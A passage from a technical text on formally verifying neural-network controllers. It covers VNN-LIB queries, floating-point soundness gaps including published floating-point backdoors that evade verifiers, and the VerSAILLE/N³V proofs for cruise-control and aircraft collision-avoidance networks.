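H[0] is then h1. Suppose the engineers want the brake to stay off whenever h1 is zero. They assert (<= H[0] 0.0) and (> U[0] 0.0), and the solver returns "unsatisfiable", because u is −0.1·h2 in that case and h2 is never negative. This condition is like those on RAVON's modules, except that it refers to a variable inside a trained network.

Other conditions compare two runs of the same network. At a given speed, the brake demand should never rise as the gap grows, a property called monotonicity. One run cannot show this. The engineers declare a second network with the clause (equal-to brake), input Y and output W, and write

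```
(assert (== X[0] Y[0]))
(assert (<= X[1] Y[1]))
(assert (< U[0] W[0]))
```

The condition describes two runs with the same speed, where the second has at least as large a gap and a larger demand. No such pair exists, because h1 is the same in both runs and h2 can only grow with the gap.

Before VNN-LIB 2.0, engineers wrote conditions relating two copies of a network by merging the copies into one ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that nobody deploys the merged file, and that a solver cannot share bounds between its two halves. With the equal-to clause in version 2.0, engineers can declare that the copies are the same, so the solver can reuse results from one for the other.

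For a retrained network, which has the same structure but different weights, the clause is isomorphic-to. Suppose retraining changes the first ReLU to ReLU(v − 4.2). The engineers want the old and new demands to differ by at most 0.25 for equal inputs, so they assert that the inputs are equal and that

```
(assert (or (> (- U[0] W[0]) 0.25)
            (< (- U[0] W[0]) -0.25)))
```

The difference never exceeds 0.2, and the query is unsatisfiable. The old network's demand is above 0.5 wherever the braking rule applies, so the new network's is above 0.25. The rule therefore holds for the new network too, without a separate proof.

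The same clause suits a network compressed by storing its weights with fewer bits. However, a query may only compare numbers of the same type, so if the compressed network outputs 16-bit numbers, the query cannot compare them with the original's 32-bit outputs.

There may be no solver that supports a query, even if the query follows the grammar. For example, a tool can declare that it supports only single networks, and many tools accept only certain arrangements of "and" and "or", which the next section covers. In the 2026 competition, all benchmarks in the main track came with a version 2.0 query. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools handled most of these queries and fell back on the version 1.0 query when the newer one contained an unknown construct.

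### "For every state, some safe action exists"

Assertions contain no quantifiers ("for all" or "there exists"). The only quantifier is an implicit "there exists" in front of the whole query, which is satisfiable if some input makes all the assertions true. If the assertions express the negation of a condition and no input satisfies them, the condition holds for all inputs, which is enough for the braking rule.

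Suppose a network takes a robot's state and a steering angle and predicts how close the robot will come to the nearest obstacle. The engineers want to know whether every state has at least one angle that keeps the robot at least a metre away. A counterexample would be a state in which every angle fails, so the query would have to be "there is a state such that, for all angles, the distance is below 1". VNN-LIB cannot express the "for all angles" part.

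If the robot can choose only among five angles, five copies of the network solve the problem. Each copy receives the same state and a different angle, and the query asserts that all five distances are below 1. If the query is unsatisfiable, every state has at least one safe angle among the five. This proof also holds if the robot can choose from a continuous range that includes those angles. But a satisfiable query is then inconclusive, because an angle between two of the five might be safe in a state where all five fail.

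The engineers can also check the steering angle that the controller outputs, instead of asking whether a safe angle exists. They declare the controller as a second network, assert that its output equals the angle that the first network takes as input, and search for a distance below 1. If there is none, the controller always outputs a safe angle, according to the predictions.

### Probability and time

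VNN-LIB cannot express how likely an input is. A query is satisfiable whether one input in a trillion breaks the condition or half of them do. Engineers may accept a sensor network that misreads at most one scene in a million, but the solver still returns a counterexample for such a network.

VNN-LIB has no way to refer to time either. An engineer can cover ten steps by chaining ten copies of a controller by hand, as in the later section on cart-pole and congestion control, but cannot write "the car eventually stops".

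### "A pedestrian is visible"

*CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for writing conditions on image networks, includes a toy problem that avoids this difficulty. The images are black and white, every white pixel is an obstacle, and the network must order a change of direction if the bottom half contains an obstacle. For a 10-by-10-pixel image, "obstacle in the bottom half" is an "or" of 50 atoms. As with the robot's camera images, nobody knows such a formula for a pedestrian, because people vary in size, posture and clothing.

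*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) considers networks that steer directly from camera images, under the premise "the road strongly bends to the right". Dropping this premise and allowing every pixel to take any value does not help, because the solver then always finds a counterexample that experts reject, such as an image without textures or something equally unlike a road.

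Most verification of image networks therefore checks local robustness in a small region around one photograph, which needs no description of the object. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the usual way to approximate the set of realistic images is to take the union of such regions around the training examples. This union leaves out images of pedestrians who look unlike any in the training examples.

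Researchers have proposed several substitutes for the missing formula. *CAMUS* uses the parameters of a simulator, such as a pedestrian's position, so the condition can refer to that position instead of the pixels. *Generate and Verify* (2020) replaces the simulator with a decoder, a neural network that turns a description of the scene into an image. With the decoder in front of the perception network, the query can cover a range of scenes, such as all distances from 5 to 20 metres. The proof applies to the images that the decoder produces, and whether real cameras produce similar ones is a statistical question.

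*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) instead trains a second network to recognise the object. The query gives this specification network and the controller the same image and asserts P > 0.5 and U ≤ 0, where P is the specification network's pedestrian score and U is the controller's brake demand. Version 2.0 can express this because it allows several networks. But the proof covers only images in which the specification network recognises a pedestrian. If neither network detects pedestrians at night, the query is unsatisfiable for those images and doesn't reveal the problem. The paper suggests that inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks, which would make shared mistakes less likely.

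### Hidden variables without a known meaning

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, the substitute is a small "characterizer" network attached to the controller's hidden neurons near the output. It learns from labelled images to tell from those neurons whether the road bends. The query stays small because it can start at those neurons instead of at the millions of pixels. But the characterizer cannot detect a bend if the earlier layers have lost that information.

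The characterizer is necessary because declaring a hidden variable names it without specifying what it represents. An engineer can assert that H[57] is above 0.5 even if nobody knows which scenes make it so, whereas the meaning of RAVON's activity signals is known.

The position of a neuron is not stable either. If the two ReLUs in the brake network are swapped, along with their weights, the network still computes the same u for every v and d, but H[0] is now ReLU(d − 15). The solver had just proved that the brake stays off whenever H[0] is zero. After the swap, that condition fails for a gap of 10 metres and a closing speed of 10, where u is 6. Retraining can cause the same kind of change without anyone noticing, so both the proof and the meaning of a condition on a hidden variable need to be rechecked after each training run.

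### Languages above VNN-LIB

VNN-LIB has no loops and no way to assert in a single statement that two whole images are equal. Giving two networks the same 224 by 224 colour image therefore takes 150,528 equalities, one for each colour value of each pixel. Cordeiro and colleagues discuss a robustness query for an image with fewer than 800 pixels. Its mathematical definition fits on one line, but the VNN-LIB version is a couple of thousand lines long, too long for anyone to check by reading.

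Engineers can write the short version in the languages Vehicle and CAISAR, and a compiler produces the queries. In Vehicle, robustness reads much like the textbook definition: for every perturbation within the limit, the network gives the image the same label as before. The compiler expands this for each pixel and can repeat it for each image in a dataset. Vehicle also checks all array dimensions before it starts a solver, and it can pass a proved condition to Agda for use in a proof about a larger system. CAISAR builds on WhyML, a language for specifying ordinary programs. It supports more verifiers than Vehicle and can use several on one problem.

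Both languages have quantifiers, but the limit described above still applies. An engineer can write "for every state, some angle" in Vehicle's notation, but it can't be compiled into a VNN-LIB query.

Higher-level languages can help with a more ordinary source of error, the conversion between the problem's units and the numbers the network takes as input. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the embedding gap. Networks often receive scaled inputs, such as v/40 instead of v, so that all values lie between −1 and 1. The premise v > 5 then has to become X[0] > 0.125. If the engineer forgets the conversion and writes X[0] > 5, no allowed input satisfies the premise. The solver immediately returns "unsatisfiable", and the rule appears proved even if the network never brakes.

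### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

As the first section mentioned, rounding can break a condition that holds over the real numbers. SoftSign, an activation function that divides x by |x| + 1, never decreases as x grows. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that its 32-bit version does:

| x | Computed result |
|---|---|
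| 15 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286 | 0.93749994 |

The second denominator is just above 16, where neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16. Rounding raises it enough that the quotient falls. A monotonicity query for this function is unsatisfiable over the reals but satisfiable in 32-bit arithmetic.

Version 1.0 gave authors no way to state whether they meant real numbers or the machine's floating-point numbers. In version 2.0, the type `float32` refers to the machine's numbers. Roy and colleagues also include a type called `real`, because most solvers calculate with real numbers. An author who declares the inputs and outputs as `real` lets the solver treat the network as a function over the reals, and accepts that the deployed network may violate a condition the solver has proved.

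Floating-point types also complicate negation. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"), and every ordering comparison with NaN is false. A brake demand of NaN satisfies neither u > 0 nor u ≤ 0, so the query for the braking rule would miss it even though the brake isn't on. Under the usual floating-point rules, adding the alternative (!= U[0] U[0]) catches this case, because NaN is the only value that differs from itself.

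### Proved networks that failed when run

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for images on which a verifier's proof and the running network disagree. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on Gurobi, and two networks, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour photographs. The search had three steps:

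1. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove that the network was robust around it.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the allowed variation of this image on which the network came closest to changing its answer.
3. They made random changes of about 0.0000002 to the pixels until the running network did change its answer.

They tried 32 images from each dataset on five implementations of the same calculation and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. They succeeded in 32 of the 64 cases that used Winograd convolution, a fast method for graphics processors, and in 50 of the 256 that used the other four implementations.

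These images were deliberately placed at the edge of what the verifier can prove, so the success rate does not estimate how often ordinary proofs fail. MIPVerify also uses floating point, so it is hard to tell how much of the error comes from the verifier. Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for a slightly larger region than needed is not guaranteed to prevent such errors, particularly if an attacker has chosen the weights.

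In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built a digit classifier as a malicious author might, with a hidden part that calculates 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. In 64-bit arithmetic the result is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24 and the result is 0. The result determines whether the network gives correct or wrong answers. One version had an accuracy of 98.11% on a 64-bit system and 0.11% on a 32-bit one. None of the ten verifier setups they tested detected this kind of backdoor.

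They argue that Jia and Rinard's attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. Their first backdoor also depends on such a difference, but others respond to the order in which the computer adds numbers, which can change the sum in floating point but not over the reals. With one of these networks, PyTorch on a graphics processor got 0.11% of the images right when it processed them singly and 98.11% in batches of ten. All ten setups detected that backdoor. Six missed a second one, which became active in one of the eight environments tested, and all missed a third, which never became active in any of them.

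*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a more reassuring result for networks that nobody has tampered with. It examines a certifier that calculates with exact fractions, so any false proof must come from rounding in the network. The certifier computes a limit on how fast the network's scores can change, and accepts an image if the winning score leads by more than this limit times the allowed distance. For three normally trained image classifiers, a search at the usual distances found no accepted test image that the running network got wrong after a permitted change, but the search was incomplete and doesn't rule out such images. False proofs did exist for distances around a millionth.

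Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 images, but this time the search refuted 24 of those. For the colour-photograph classifier, a similar change produced 370 false proofs, 7.9% of the accepted images. Rounding therefore matters most when engineers verify a network from a source they don't trust, or when a proof succeeds by a very small margin.

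His remedy is a certifier that also bounds the rounding error. On the digit classifier, the share of test images both correctly classified and certified fell only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On the colour photographs it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% with additional measurements of the network before deployment. Checking the program code directly is much further from practical use. Manino and colleagues ran eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, and on average the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% wrongly.

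The competition has changed its rules on counterexamples for this reason. Under the tolerance of earlier years, one tool could be right to claim a proof of a condition that another tool had correctly refuted. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the query exactly. If the output misses its constraint by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample no longer counts against a tool that claimed a proof.

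Declaring a network as float32 specifies the number format but not the order in which the computer adds the numbers, and the ONNX file doesn't specify the order either. According to Szász and colleagues, a verifier that calculates bounds can be sound for a deployed network if the order is fixed and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps, coarse enough that rounding the result removes any error. In the extreme case, weights and activations take only two values, and sound and complete verifiers already exist for such networks.

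## A vertical collision-avoidance network: nonlinear conditions with many cases

A network could meet all ten ACAS Xu conditions and still steer an aircraft into a collision a few decisions later, because each condition covers only one decision. Teuber and colleagues instead derive the condition from a proof about the physics. A network that meets it at every decision keeps the car or aircraft safe indefinitely. But this condition multiplies variables and splits into many cases, so ordinary neural-network verifiers do not accept it.

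### A condition derived from a proof

Their introductory example is a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. Let d be the gap in metres and v the closing speed, which is negative when the gap is growing. At least once every T seconds, the controller picks an acceleration a between −B, which is full braking, and A. (The original formulas switch between sign conventions. Here, braking is always negative.)

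A control envelope describes every action that a safe controller may take, without specifying which one it should take. For the car, it has three alternatives:

- brake fully: a = −B
- hold the speed: a = 0, if 2B(d − Tv) > v²
- choose any a from −B to A, if 2B(d − Tv − aT²/2) > (v + aT)² and (v + aT > 0 or v < 0 or v² < −2ad)

Full braking from a closing speed of v takes v²/(2B) metres. The second alternative requires the gap to exceed this braking distance after another T seconds at the current speed. The third makes the same comparison after T seconds of acceleration a. If the car stops closing in before the T seconds are over, the gap is smallest at that moment, and the last bracket requires it to be positive then.

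Suppose B is 5 metres per second squared, T is one second, the gap is 30 metres and the closing speed is 15 metres per second. If the car holds its speed, the gap after one second will be 15 metres, but the car will need 22.5 metres to brake. Holding the speed is therefore not allowed, because 10 × 15 = 150 is less than 15² = 225. If the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the gap after one second will be 16.5 metres and the closing speed will be 12 metres per second. This is allowed, because 10 × 16.5 = 165 is more than 12² = 144.

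Teuber and colleagues proved that a car within this envelope never hits the car in front. They used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, which describes systems that combine program steps with continuous motion. The proof relies on an invariant, a formula that holds at the start and that every allowed action preserves:

d > 0 and v² ≤ 2Bd

In words, the gap is at least the braking distance. A method called ModelPlex then turns the envelope into a monitor, a formula over the current state and the chosen action that is true only if the envelope allows the action. For the car, the monitor consists of the three alternatives above.

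Engineers can write envelopes by hand, take them from earlier research or generate them. *CESAR* (2023) presents a method for generating them automatically and applies it to a train, which may always brake but may accelerate only if it is far enough from the end of its track.

### Safety without a time limit

VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, searches for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's action violates the monitor. If the query is unsatisfiable, safety follows by induction. The car starts in a state that satisfies the invariant. The network picks an allowed action, which preserves the invariant until the next decision, when the same argument applies. The gap therefore stays positive however long the trip lasts, although the solver checks only single decisions.

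The car with a gap of 30 metres shows why this works. If the network holds the speed there, the car doesn't crash within the next second, but after that even full braking can't prevent a crash. The monitor already counts the decision to hold the speed as a violation. The invariant excludes states from which no controller could prevent a crash, so the solver doesn't return them as counterexamples.

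As with the contract for a learned robot module, the guarantee holds for any network that satisfies the condition. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, makes the same point. After retraining, engineers have to recheck only the network.

The guarantee also depends on every assumption in the physical model. The model assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed, the brakes always deliver B, and the controller runs at least every T seconds on correct measurements. If the car in front brakes suddenly, the proof no longer applies.

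Teuber and colleagues also restricted the range of values, checking their cruise-control networks only for gaps up to 100 and relative speeds between −200 and 200. Their theorem allows this by adding a range test to the physical model. The test discards every run that leaves the range, so "unlimited time" means for as long as the car stays within it.

Finally, the proof treats the network as a function over the real numbers, so rounding could invalidate the proof. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) includes sensing, calculation and actuation errors in the safety proof. It models control as a game in which one player chooses the actions and the other introduces the errors.

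### Why standard verifiers do not accept the query

As the first section mentioned, most neural-network verifiers require a normalized query:

(constraints on the inputs) and (alternative 1 or alternative 2 or …)

All constraints must also be linear.

The cruise-control query breaks both rules. It contains v² and the product of a and d, which are not linear. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) gives a simpler example in which the controller sets the speed directly. The condition then requires only that the distance travelled in T seconds is less than the gap, and most verifiers could check it. But real controllers set an acceleration, and the braking distance depends on the square of the speed.

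The negated monitor's logical structure also does not fit a normalized query, which has a single input region. With the full constraints, the negated monitor expands to 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 alternatives. Some of them contain 2B(d − Tv) ≤ v², a constraint on the inputs alone, and others do not, so the alternatives apply to different parts of the input space.

The aircraft query is far larger. Its networks belong to VCAS, which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes as an open-source proof of concept inspired by early ACAS X prototypes. VCAS gives vertical advisories, while ACAS Xu gives turns. It has a separate network for each previous advisory, with six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs, 270 in total. Each network scores nine advisories, and the highest score wins:

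- "clear of conflict"
- do not climb, or do not descend
- climb, or descend, at 1,500 feet per minute or more
- strengthen the climb, or the descent, to at least 1,500 feet per minute
- strengthen the climb, or the descent, to at least 2,500 feet per minute

The physical model assumes that the pilot responds with an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, or a third for the "strengthen" advisories. At a quarter of gravity, an aircraft in level flight that is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) takes about 3.1 seconds to reach that rate and gains 39 feet as it does so. After six seconds it has gained about 111 feet, barely more than the 100 feet of vertical separation needed to avoid a near mid-air collision.

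The height follows a curve during the acceleration and a straight line afterwards, so the formula needs a case for each phase, and the numbers differ between advisories. Teuber and colleagues took the envelope and invariant from Jeannin and colleagues' earlier proof about ACAS X. The resulting queries had up to 112 distinct atoms, with "and" and "or" nested up to nine levels deep.

Only the highest-scoring advisory matters, so the team simplified the problem before the search by introducing one atom for each advisory, stating that its score is the highest. Comparing every pair of scores would have made the solver consider all 362,880 possible rankings of the nine advisories.

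### How Mosaic divides the query

Mosaic, the second part of the method, turns such a query into normalized linear ones. It has four steps.

**Approximating curves.** Mosaic encloses each curved constraint between straight-edged ones. Take d ≥ v²/200, which is the invariant's second part for B = 100, and let v lie between 0 and 100. A very coarse approximation is

(v > 50 and d ≥ 50) or (v ≤ 50 and d ≥ 12.5)

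Whenever this approximation is true, so is the original constraint. But the original constraint can also be true when the approximation is false. At a speed of 60, the curve requires a gap of only 18, so a gap of 30 satisfies the original constraint but not the approximation. A second approximation on the other side of the curve limits the size of this doubtful area. Mosaic adds both approximations to the query and keeps the curved constraint, so the meaning of the query doesn't change.

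Mosaic divides the input space into regions that don't overlap, which Teuber and colleagues compare to the tiles of a mosaic. To find each region, a SAT solver and an arithmetic solver first look for a combination of atoms that satisfies the query, as in DPLL(T). Mosaic then fixes the linear constraints on the inputs, which define the region, and collects all unsafe outputs for that region into a single DNF. These constraints and the DNF form a normalized query.

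Ordinary DPLL(T) would instead produce a separate query for each pair of an input region and an unsafe output region. In one example, three input regions have seven unsafe output regions between them, so DPLL(T) needs seven queries and Mosaic needs three. For each query, nnenum, the verifier that Mosaic uses here, calculates every output that the network can produce from the input region. This takes a lot of computation, and DPLL(T) would repeat it for each unsafe output region paired with the same input region.

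**Finding suspected counterexamples.** nnenum receives only the linear constraints. Leaving out the nonlinear ones can produce false alarms but cannot make nnenum miss a violation. For each suspected counterexample, nnenum also returns the surrounding region in which no ReLU changes phase.

Within such a region, the network is a single linear function of its inputs, so Mosaic can check a suspected counterexample exactly. It substitutes this function into the original curved constraints and gives the resulting formula to the SMT solver Z3. The formula has variables only for the network's inputs, not for its 270 ReLUs. If the formula has no solution, the suspected counterexample came from the approximation, and Mosaic discards it.

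The last step makes the method complete as well as sound. Approximation mainly saves time. On a cruise-control network with 256 ReLUs, Mosaic took 228 seconds and discarded 5,658 false alarms without approximation. With the coarsest approximation, it took 87 seconds and discarded 1,889. The next finer setting took 300 seconds, because finer approximations also create more queries.

The table shows how much the division reduces the number of cases for the aircraft networks.

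| Previous advisory | Combinations by logic alone | Possible combinations | Mosaic queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | 117.5 million | 9,900 | 1,700 |
| Do not descend | 88.9 million | 10,400 | 1,800 |
| Descend at 1,500 | 451.3 billion | 58,800 | 12,500 |
| Climb at 1,500 | 374.4 billion | 62,500 | 13,100 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | 9.1 trillion | 64,100 | 18,600 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | 18.2 trillion | 76,000 | 21,800 |
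| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | 39.0 trillion | 66,700 | 19,000 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | 19.4 trillion | 67,700 | 18,600 |

The first column gives the number of combinations when atoms are treated as bare symbols, so it includes impossible ones, such as a height both above 500 feet and below 100 feet. These counts are upper limits, and a rewriting program with good rules might produce fewer combinations. The second column counts only combinations that some values can satisfy.

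Most of the reduction from 39 trillion to 19,000 comes from discarding impossible combinations before the program has written them all out. Grouping the unsafe outputs by input region then reduces the remaining 66,700 queries to 19,000, a factor of about 3.5. This second saving is much smaller, but it means fewer calls to the network verifier, which is the slow part.

### The cost of polynomial arithmetic

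Alfred Tarski published a procedure in 1951 that decides every formula with sums and products of real numbers, including the queries for ReLU networks here. The safety theorem of VerSAILLE also covers networks with sigmoids, but sigmoids contain the exponential function, so the procedure no longer guarantees an answer.

A decidable problem can still take too long to solve in practice. The usual procedure, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, divides the space of all variables into cells in which no polynomial changes sign. Its running time can grow like 2^(2^V) for V variables, so each additional variable can square it.

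Encoding the whole network as one polynomial formula would add a variable for each ReLU. For M atoms, N ReLUs and I inputs, Teuber and colleagues give these worst cases:

- one formula for the whole network: 2^(M + 2^(N + I))
- Mosaic: 2^(M + N + 2^I)

Three inputs of the aircraft networks vary in level flight. With 112 atoms and 270 ReLUs, Mosaic's exponent is 112 + 270 + 8 = 390. The exponent for the single formula contains 2^273, which has 83 digits. Running even 2^390 steps would be impossible, but in practice most combinations of atoms and phases never occur.

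An experiment with two 256-ReLU cruise-control networks, one unsafe and the other a retrained version, confirms the difference. The team gave both problems to six general solvers, with a limit of 12 hours. Mathematica ran out of memory, while dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT ran out of time. Z3 and its variant Z3++ returned "unknown" after 8 to 43 minutes. The team's own tool, N³V, found the counterexamples in 87 seconds and completed the proof for the retrained network in 124 seconds.

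About 3% of the first network's inputs led to unsafe actions. The team restarted training and began about 13% of all runs in the counterexample regions that N³V had found. After two rounds, violations remained only at gaps below 0.08 and relative speeds close to zero, where a simple emergency brake can take over.

Closed-loop tools did much worse on cruise control. The team tested four of them on 0.009% of the states, and only NNV reached a result. It took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving. These tools are designed for a fixed time span, so the comparison mostly shows that they do not suit a task without one.

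### Eight results for level flight

The team examined intruders that fly level. The intruder could be up to 8,000 feet above or below the aircraft, which could itself climb or descend at up to 100 feet per second. A possible near collision was between 6 and 40 seconds away. N³V ran on a laptop processor.

| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions | Hours until the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
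| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | – | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 0.04 |
| Climb at 1,500 | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 0.08 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 0.97 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 0.36 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 1.39 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 0.53 |

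A tool without Mosaic's last step, the exact check, could not have shown that the network for "do not climb" was safe, because the approximated constraints alone produced false alarms.

The long times for the unsafe networks come from listing every counterexample region. An engineer who only wants to know whether a violation exists could stop after 2 to 83 minutes. The number of regions counts pieces on which the network is linear, and it doesn't measure the danger because one large piece can contain more unsafe states than a thousand small ones.

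In one counterexample, the aircraft had received an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the network then advised a descent at the same rate. A near collision followed six seconds later. Such a reversal is dangerous because it leaves the aircraft close to its original height. An aircraft that is climbing at exactly 1,500 feet per minute and accelerates downward at a third of gravity until it descends at that rate is back at its original height after 4.7 seconds and only about 33 feet below it after six. If it had kept climbing, it would have gained 150 feet in those six seconds.

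The two "safe" results have limits. As in earlier work, the check leaves out "clear of conflict", so a network could pass even if it wrongly gives the all-clear. Each result also covers only one network's advisories. If the "do not climb" network advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the network for that advisory makes the next decision, and that network is unsafe. The induction would cover the whole system only if every network that can take over passed the check. For intruders that climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples even for the two networks that were safe in level flight.

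Simulation can miss such faults. In another experiment, the team trained a network to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind. The Zeppelin flew 30,000 simulated time steps without a crash, but N³V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. Crashes require particular sequences of gusts, which the simulator almost never produced because it generated every gust at random.

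### How large the network can be

These networks, with 270 ReLUs, were the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified. They report that contemporary work on other conditions over the whole input space handled networks with up to 100 ReLUs, and that earlier proofs of unlimited-time safety in similar settings handled at most 30 nodes. Local robustness checks sometimes handle networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but each check covers only a tiny part of the input space, where bounds determine the phase of most ReLUs in advance.

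Besides network size, the form of the condition and the number of inputs limit what can be checked. NeuralSAT has solved condition 7 of ACAS Xu, which covers nearly the full input range of a network with 300 ReLUs, but that condition is linear and its negation has two alternatives. The largest aircraft query here splits into about 20,000 parts with curved boundaries. The exact check can also take time doubly exponential in the number of inputs. It is manageable for three inputs but would not be for a camera image with thousands of pixels, even if someone could write the envelope in terms of pixels.

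### Highway driving, crosswind and a medical device

Prebet and colleagues applied the method to a network for highway driving. Their physical model is more realistic than the one in the first cruise-control example, because the car in front may brake or accelerate at any time, and reaction time and braking power may vary within limits. The network selects braking, idling or accelerating.

The networks supplied with the case study did not fit the model. In the written specification, "brake" slows the car down, but in the simulator it lowered a target speed by one step. If a car was driving at 10 with a target of 20, braking reduced the target to 15, and the car sped up. A proof based on the specification would not have applied to these networks, so the team trained its own.

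N³V, now called NCubeV, found 14,917 counterexample regions in 3.6 hours. Simulations from these regions produced 538 crashes in normal traffic, all of which braking would have prevented, and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop. During training, the simulated traffic had rarely braked hard. The team could still use the network by checking each action against the monitor during driving and replacing forbidden ones. In 1,000 test runs with emergency stops, this reduced the crash rate from 99.6% to zero.

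The team then trained a second network with many more emergency stops. They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons, because the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with network size. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs. However, NCubeV found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours, and simulations starting in these regions produced thousands of crashes.

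In 221 of the simulated crashes, the car would have crashed even with emergency braking, although the proof about the physics rules this out. This happened because the simulator calculated motion in steps that were too coarse. With finer steps, these crashes disappeared, but almost all of the crashes caused by the network remained.

With VerSAILLE, people still have to connect the proof about the physics to the proof about the network. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, point out that the two proofs come from different programs and that Teuber and colleagues joined them with pen and paper. A mistake in copying the condition from one program to the other could invalidate the result. Daggitt and colleagues instead write the condition once, in the language Vehicle. Vehicle's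 compiler then produces the queries for the verifier and a matching statement for one of four theorem provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL or Imandra.

Their first example is a car in a crosswind. It never leaves the road if the wind changes by at most 1 per time step, the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25, and the network satisfies this condition:

if |s| ≤ 3.25 and |r| ≤ 3.25, then |u + 2s − r| < 1.25

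In this condition, s is the current sensor reading, r is the previous one and u is the network's change to the car's sideways speed. The condition is linear because the model moves in discrete steps. Its negation has only two alternatives, so an ordinary verifier can check the condition. The result still holds for a drive of any length. Daggitt and colleagues also proved that a medical device whose state changes continuously stays safe for unlimited time. They believe this is the first proof of its kind in a general-purpose theorem prover.

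## Binarized networks and decision trees: controllers that are themselves Boolean formulas

The aircraft and car networks needed special verifiers after they were trained. Engineers can also choose a kind of controller that suits a solver from the start. In a binarized neural network, the weights and the neurons' outputs take only two values, so the whole network can be written in CNF and given to a SAT solver. A decision tree is already a set of rules in DNF. Both kinds limit what the controller can compute, which may reduce its performance.

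### A neuron that counts votes

The two values are usually 1 and −1. A binarized neuron multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the sum is at least a threshold C. Each product is 1 if the input agrees with its weight and −1 if it doesn't, so if m inputs agree, the sum is m − (n − m) = 2m − n. The neuron therefore outputs 1 exactly when the number of agreements is at least (C + n)/2, rounded up.

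A trained neuron also contains ordinary decimal numbers, because a step called batch normalization shifts and rescales the sum. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, show how to remove these numbers without any approximation. One of their example neurons has two inputs, x1 and x2, and after all the rescaling it fires if

0.06(x1 − x2) + 0.076 ≥ 0

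The difference x1 − x2 can only be −2, 0 or 2, and the left side is negative only for −2. The neuron therefore fires unless x1 is −1 and x2 is 1. It computes "x1 or not x2", with 1 as "true" and −1 as "false".

Suppose a brake neuron has three true/false inputs with weight 1: NEAR and FAST from the first section, and LIGHTS, which is true if the car in front shows its brake lights. It fires when at least two of them are true. Six clauses describe it completely:

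(not NEAR or not FAST or BRAKE) and  
(not NEAR or not LIGHTS or BRAKE) and  
(not FAST or not LIGHTS or BRAKE) and  
(NEAR or FAST or not BRAKE) and  
(NEAR or LIGHTS or not BRAKE) and  
(FAST or LIGHTS or not BRAKE)

The first three clauses switch the brake on when any two inputs are true, and the last three keep it off when any two are false. The braking rule from the first section, "if NEAR and FAST then BRAKE", is the first clause, so the solver immediately finds the query "NEAR and FAST and not BRAKE" unsatisfiable. If LIGHTS had weight −1, "LIGHTS" and "not LIGHTS" would swap places in every clause.

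### Counters for larger neurons

"At least two of three" is a cardinality constraint, a condition on how many literals are true. The direct method above needs a clause for every group of inputs that can decide the output. A neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 needs one for every group of 50 inputs and every group of 51, or about 2 × 10^29 clauses.

Narodytska and colleagues use sequential counters instead. A counter goes through the inputs one at a time and keeps a running total. Its variable r(i, j) is true exactly when at least j of the first i inputs are true:

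r(i, j) exactly when r(i−1, j) or (input i and r(i−1, j−1))

In words, there are at least j true inputs so far if there already were before this input, or if there were j − 1 and this one is true as well. Suppose NEAR is true, FAST is false and LIGHTS is true:

| After input | At least one true | At least two true |
|---|---|---|
| NEAR | yes | no |
| FAST | yes | no |
| LIGHTS | yes | yes |

The last entry is the neuron's output. Each entry takes at most four clauses, so the neuron with 100 inputs needs about 5,000 extra variables and at most 20,000 clauses. As in Tseitin's transformation, the extra variables keep the formula short.

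The network's last layer outputs the label with the highest score. Comparing two scores also reduces to a cardinality constraint, so the same counters can encode it.

### The first experiments

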